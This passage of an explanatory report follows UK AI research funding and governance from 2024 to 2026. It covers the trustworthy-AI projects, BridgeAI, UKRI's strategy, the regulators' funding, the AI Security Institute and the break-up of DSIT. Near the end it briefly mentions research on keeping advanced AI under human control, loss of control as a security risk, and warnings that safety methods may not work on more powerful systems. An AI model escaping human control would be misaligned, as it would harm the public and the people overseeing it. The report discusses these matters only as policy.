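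The money was real, since the hubs and projects still had to receive their grants, but "over £100 million" is a poor measure of how much extra the government decided to spend on AI in February 2024. The increase could have been £10 million, or nothing if PoliticsHome was right about the whole package.

### Was it enough?

Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat digital economy spokesperson in the House of Lords, called the £100 million "a drop in the ocean", but his main complaint was about enforcement. He told PoliticsHome that regulators had "no teeth" and that technology companies did not have to follow their guidance. He also said that more research would not be particularly helpful because companies such as DeepMind had already described the risks.

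Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was more positive. He said the government had acted on some of the committee's recommendations, especially on making sure regulators could deal with AI. In the committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, he welcomed the review of gaps in regulators' powers, which the committee had asked for in August 2023. He thought Parliament should legislate faster if companies ignored regulators or a gap in the regulators' powers appeared, and he expected the central function to notice such problems in time.

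Both men were talking mostly about the regulators and the central function, which received very little of the money. They disagreed about whether regulators lacked expertise or legal power. In the consultation, more than a quarter of the regulators who answered a question about their needs told DSIT that more AI expertise would help them apply the principles. But around a third of those who answered a question about legal duties wanted further legislation, and many suggested wider powers for regulators. The £10 million could help with expertise, but neither it, the nine hubs nor the fund's 21 projects could give a regulator the power to investigate a foreign developer.

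PoliticsHome described the £100 million as money "to support the regulation of AI" and said the hubs would research how to use AI responsibly. That description would make Clement-Jones's criticism more damaging than it should be, because a chemistry laboratory would then count as a failed attempt at regulation. Most of the package was ordinary research funding, so it is fairer to judge the hubs by their science. The government encouraged the confusion by announcing the hubs in a document about regulation and giving a single figure for the whole package.

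## What happened to the money and the institutions after February 2024

By the time most of the 21 trustworthy-AI projects were due to finish, the UK had a Labour government and the fund's budget was ending. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, which had been responsible for UKRI, the central risk function and the AI Safety Institute.

### The 21 trustworthy-AI projects

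The titles UKRI published suggest that about six of the 21 projects were building tools to check or manage other AI systems. The company nquiringminds worked on a "Trusted AI Bill of Materials", which would presumably list the data, models and software inside an AI product. Holistic AI planned a platform to manage AI risks and support new insurance products.

RAIQC's project was probably the most useful to a regulator, because it was developing tools to evaluate medical-imaging AI before sale and monitor it afterwards, and medical-device regulators need evidence from both stages. Aival was writing software that would let hospital staff test commercial radiology products themselves. A product can do well in its manufacturer's trials but worse in a hospital with different scanners or patients, so local tests could catch faults that the trials missed.

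Two other companies each worked on a single fault. Algomo worked on made-up facts in customer-service chatbots' answers, and Wyser studied bias in speech recognition. Most of the rest were making AI products for particular industries, such as logistics, construction and energy. Visualist Technologies, for example, proposed an explainable "creative copilot" for interior designers, which customers may well want but which would be of little use to a regulator. This mix is unsurprising, since Innovate UK had scored the entries largely as business proposals.

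When UKRI showcased the fund's first two years, the AI projects it picked out were the art packaging, an automated environment for dairy cows and a system to support brain tumour surgery. It picked none of the 21, but many of those had only just finished or were still running, so their absence is weak evidence about their quality.

### BridgeAI and the end of the fund

The government that took office in July 2024 kept the fund's AI money but cut larger plans. It announced the £32 million for 98 BridgeAI projects a week after shelving £1.3 billion of technology funding, according to City AM's *UK Government doles out £32m for AI projects*. The cuts included £800 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh and £500 million for computing power for AI researchers. The government revived the supercomputer in its 2025 spending review, with up to £750 million, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

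The fund's three-year budget ended in March 2025, although UKRI described its investments as running from 2023 "to 2025 and beyond". By that March, the fund had supported more than 600 projects across its four technologies, involving 621 businesses and 92 universities and colleges. Responsible AI UK is funded until 2028. Besides its three main projects, the consortium's May 2024 awards included one on how responsible AI can raise productivity and another on giving the public a say in AI design, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024).

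BridgeAI also continued, and by the end of 2025 it had supported more than 5,000 organisations and awarded £74.6 million in grants to more than 820 projects, according to Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026). The fund's known BridgeAI awards cover 381 projects and £65 million. If the larger total includes all of these, the other 440 or so projects received less than £10 million between them, an average of about £22,000 each. So most of the 820 projects were probably very small, and another funder must have paid for part of the grants.

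These figures come from Digital Catapult, an innovation agency that helps deliver BridgeAI and wrote the review for Innovate UK. The programme does not appear to have a published independent evaluation. The headline figures count organisations, people, projects, grants and courses, so they provide little evidence about UKRI's original aim of raising productivity. In the foreword, Innovate UK's director for AI, Sara El-Hanfy, credited BridgeAI with the "implementation" of 820 projects, but the review's summary counts them only as funded. The difference matters because Innovate UK reported that businesses still struggled to turn pilots into working products. It blamed limited access to data, complicated regulation and the lack of trust that the £19 million competition was meant to reduce.

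In its next phase, BridgeAI will cover more of the economy and do more to build large British AI companies. The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is a closer successor to the fund's work on trustworthy AI. Ministers announced it in September 2025 in the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. Assurance means checking whether an AI system works as claimed and is safe to use. The new fund is for assurance tools, so it should produce more products like those RAIQC and Aival were making and fewer general business tools, such as copilots for interior designers.

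### The hubs and UKRI's AI strategy

The nine hubs are about halfway through their five-year grants. Their memberships overlap a good deal. Imperial College London belongs to seven of them, according to the partners listed in the Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*. The Erlangen hub, led from Oxford, applies pure mathematics to the design of AI systems. INFORMED-AI, led from Bristol, uses information theory to study the limits of AI, aiming to make it more reliable and private.

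In February 2026 UKRI published its first AI strategy, with £1.6 billion for the four years to 2030. This is UKRI's largest single area of investment for the period, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The average of £400 million a year is far more than the fund ever had for AI, but the comparison overstates the increase, because the £1.6 billion covers AI programmes across the whole of UKRI, including work it does on the government's behalf, whereas the fund was one programme among several. Like the one in February 2024, the announcement also repeated earlier promises, in this case £137 million for AI in science and £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer.

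"Championing responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of the strategy's six priorities, but the government did not say in the announcement how much of the £1.6 billion this priority would get. It did say that BRAID fellows were working inside DSIT, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which several regulators coordinate their work. The fellows work on subjects such as AI regulation and safety. Their placements are probably the clearest evidence that UKRI kept its vague February 2024 promise to connect its research with regulators, though they came from the AHRC's small programme rather than the fund or the hubs.

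The strategy's first major investment was a pair of research laboratories, announced on 23 June 2026. EPSRC will provide up to £60 million over six years, and the government will add computing power worth tens of millions of pounds, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. The original plan was to fund one laboratory with £40 million. UKRI gave each laboratory about £8 million at first, and the rest depends on an assessment in autumn 2026.

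David Barber of University College London leads one of the two laboratories, SOFAIR, and also leads the hub on generative models. SOFAIR will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Jakob Foerster leads the other, BOLD, at Oxford. It will look for ways for AI to learn without huge central data centres. UKRI wants both laboratories to work with the existing hubs.

Like the hubs, the laboratories are mainly meant to advance AI. Barber wants to fix basic problems such as inaccurate answers, and Foerster wants systems "better aligned with human needs", so some of the work could make AI safer. But the stated reasons for the investment are lower costs, wider adoption and less dependence on foreign companies. Open-source AI also poses a safety risk, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once other people have downloaded it.

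### The regulators' £10 million

After the February 2024 announcement, DSIT was still designing the mechanism for distributing the regulators' money, according to its reply republished by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business. The department expected to launch the fund that summer and allocate the money during 2024–25 and 2025–26.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on AI, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024. The committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge". It pointed out that Ofcom already had to take on broad new powers under the Online Safety Act while working out how to deal with AI, and that other regulators would have to run expensive investigations.

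The committee calculated that an equal share for each of 14 regulators would be about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, as the law firm Wiggin reported. This comparison does not show how much regulators need, which depends on their staff and caseload. The committee's suggestion of a one-off or recurring levy on the industry is more useful, because a recurring levy could pay for permanent specialists, whom regulators cannot easily hire with a two-year grant.

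By the time the government replied in January 2025, Labour was in power. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the government promised to make sure that regulators had "the right expertise and resources" and to fund their AI capabilities. Whittaker mentions no new sum or levy.

In September 2025 the government announced £2.7 million to improve regulators' AI capabilities. The energy regulator Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation were among those due to benefit, according to Electronic Specifier's *£2.7m government fund to support streamlining AI*. Their projects included using AI to analyse accident reports and a pilot on nuclear waste. Such projects help regulators use AI in their own work and approve products faster, whereas DSIT had mainly wanted the regulator funding it announced in February 2024 to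 help them examine other people's AI.

It is unclear whether the £2.7 million was part of the £10 million. The government does not appear to have published an account of how it spent the £10 million, so people outside government cannot tell which regulators benefited or whether they received all of it.

In 2024 the government asked 14 regulators how they were responding to the risks and opportunities of AI. The emphasis had moved towards growth by January 2026, when the Secretary of State wrote to 19 regulators asking for plans on enabling "safe AI-powered innovation". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the request in a written answer.

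### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The committee was more positive about the Institute, whose researchers it found impressive, but it worried about reports that the Institute was struggling to get access to companies' models before release. It asked the government to name any models the Institute had been unable to test. The government replied that the Institute was working with several developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive. The public therefore had no reliable way to know whether companies were keeping their pledges.

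The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Institute's recruitment notice *AI Risk Analysis Lead* gives its current focus as risks "with security implications": chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crimes such as fraud, and loss of control. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* called the change a "significant narrowing of focus" and complained that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority.

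The Institute originally planned to test for discrimination and privacy harms, the area where its work overlapped most with the responsible-AI research that UKRI funds. That overlap shrank when the Institute stopped focusing on bias. The new remit fits the Institute's strengths, since university researchers can study bias without secret information. But the Institute's tests would now be less likely to help the hypothetical accountancy firm in DSIT's response, whose recruitment tool had inherited bias from a foreign company's model.

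Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, pledged £240 million to the Institute in the 2025 spending review. If this covers the same four years as UKRI's £1.6 billion, it comes to £60 million a year, or about 15% of UKRI's spending on AI. That is a large sum for one research team. At that rate, the fund's £19 million for trustworthy AI equals about four months of the Institute's funding.

### The end of DSIT and the central risk function

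Burnham broke up DSIT in his first week as Prime Minister. Its work went to the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Ministers wanted to spread science and technology policy across government. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) thought AI policy was the most fragmented area after the change.

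| Work on AI | Where it went in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| New AI Taskforce | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| AI adoption and preparedness, frontier and emerging technologies | Business department |
| Government Digital Service and the government's AI incubator | Culture department |
| Central risk function | Unclear |

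The Institute joined a new AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The move brought the Institute closer to the Prime Minister, which may give its warnings more weight. The Taskforce is meant to improve public services and economic growth, and ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as their model. Work on AI adoption and safety, which the government had separated in 2023, is now in the same office again, though in different teams.

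Much less public information is available about the central risk function. In February 2024 DSIT said it would consult that year on its register of AI risks, but no published version of the register has been found. In March 2025 DSIT hired the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash for a seven-week "Risk Register Restructure Study for AI" worth £49,780, according to the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025). The notice does not name the risk function, but if the study concerned the same register, DSIT had a version by then and was unhappy with its structure.

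The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* did give the risk function some practical work. It encouraged departments to log their AI risks and share the logs with the Government Digital Service and the function's team. The team could then decide which risks to map in more detail. This helps the government manage its own AI but does not replace a register for the whole economy, since a department's log would not include a private employer's recruitment software.

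The break-up made the central risk function's job harder because the government's AI policy teams are now scattered, as the regulators already were. The function's team may have gone to the business department with "preparedness". A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he expected to get nothing done until September or October 2026, while officials settled into their new departments. That delay should be temporary, but the function also needs information from the Institute, and the two may no longer share a department.

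### Grants that joined UKRI and the Institute

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Donelan announced £8.5 million for Systemic AI Safety grants, which the Institute would run with UKRI. "Systemic" here refers to the systems in which people use AI, such as hospitals, banks and energy networks, as well as to the model itself. The first round opened in October 2024 and offered £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. Researchers could study threats such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, or what happens when an AI system fails unexpectedly in a sector such as finance.

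These grants are close to the fund's own work on responsible AI because they start from how people use a system. The Alignment Project, which the Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million, focuses more on frontier safety. It funds research on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend and keeping them under human control. Its backers include UKRI, Canada's AI Safety Institute, and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

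Both programmes are small compared with the Institute's £240 million, but unlike the fund's competition, they gave university researchers a way to enter the Institute's field.

### Binding rules for frontier developers

In a February 2024 press release, the UK government made a case for "future targeted, binding requirements" on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems, but it did not propose a law at that point. The committee concluded in May that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary promises proved insufficient.

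Labour went further at first. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* reports that its January 2025 reply promised to consult shortly on "highly targeted" legislation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". Labour also promised to give the Institute a basis in law. Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025. By November 2025, ministers were stressing existing law instead. Narayan told Parliament that AI was "already regulated" and that existing regulators should oversee most systems at the point of use. The white paper had taken the same position, though in 2024 DSIT had doubts about applying it to the most capable models.

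Pressure for a stricter law grew in 2026. In September, more than 70 members of both Houses of Parliament asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The following month, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

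Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the Institute is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies that voluntarily let its researchers test their models might be less willing if the results could lead to penalties, but a legal right of access would mean the Institute no longer had to rely on their goodwill.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that countries should urgently agree on this, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global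 action* (2026). The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A G20 deal could influence American and Chinese developers, whom British regulators struggle to reach, but Parliament would still have to pass a law before any UK body could enforce it.
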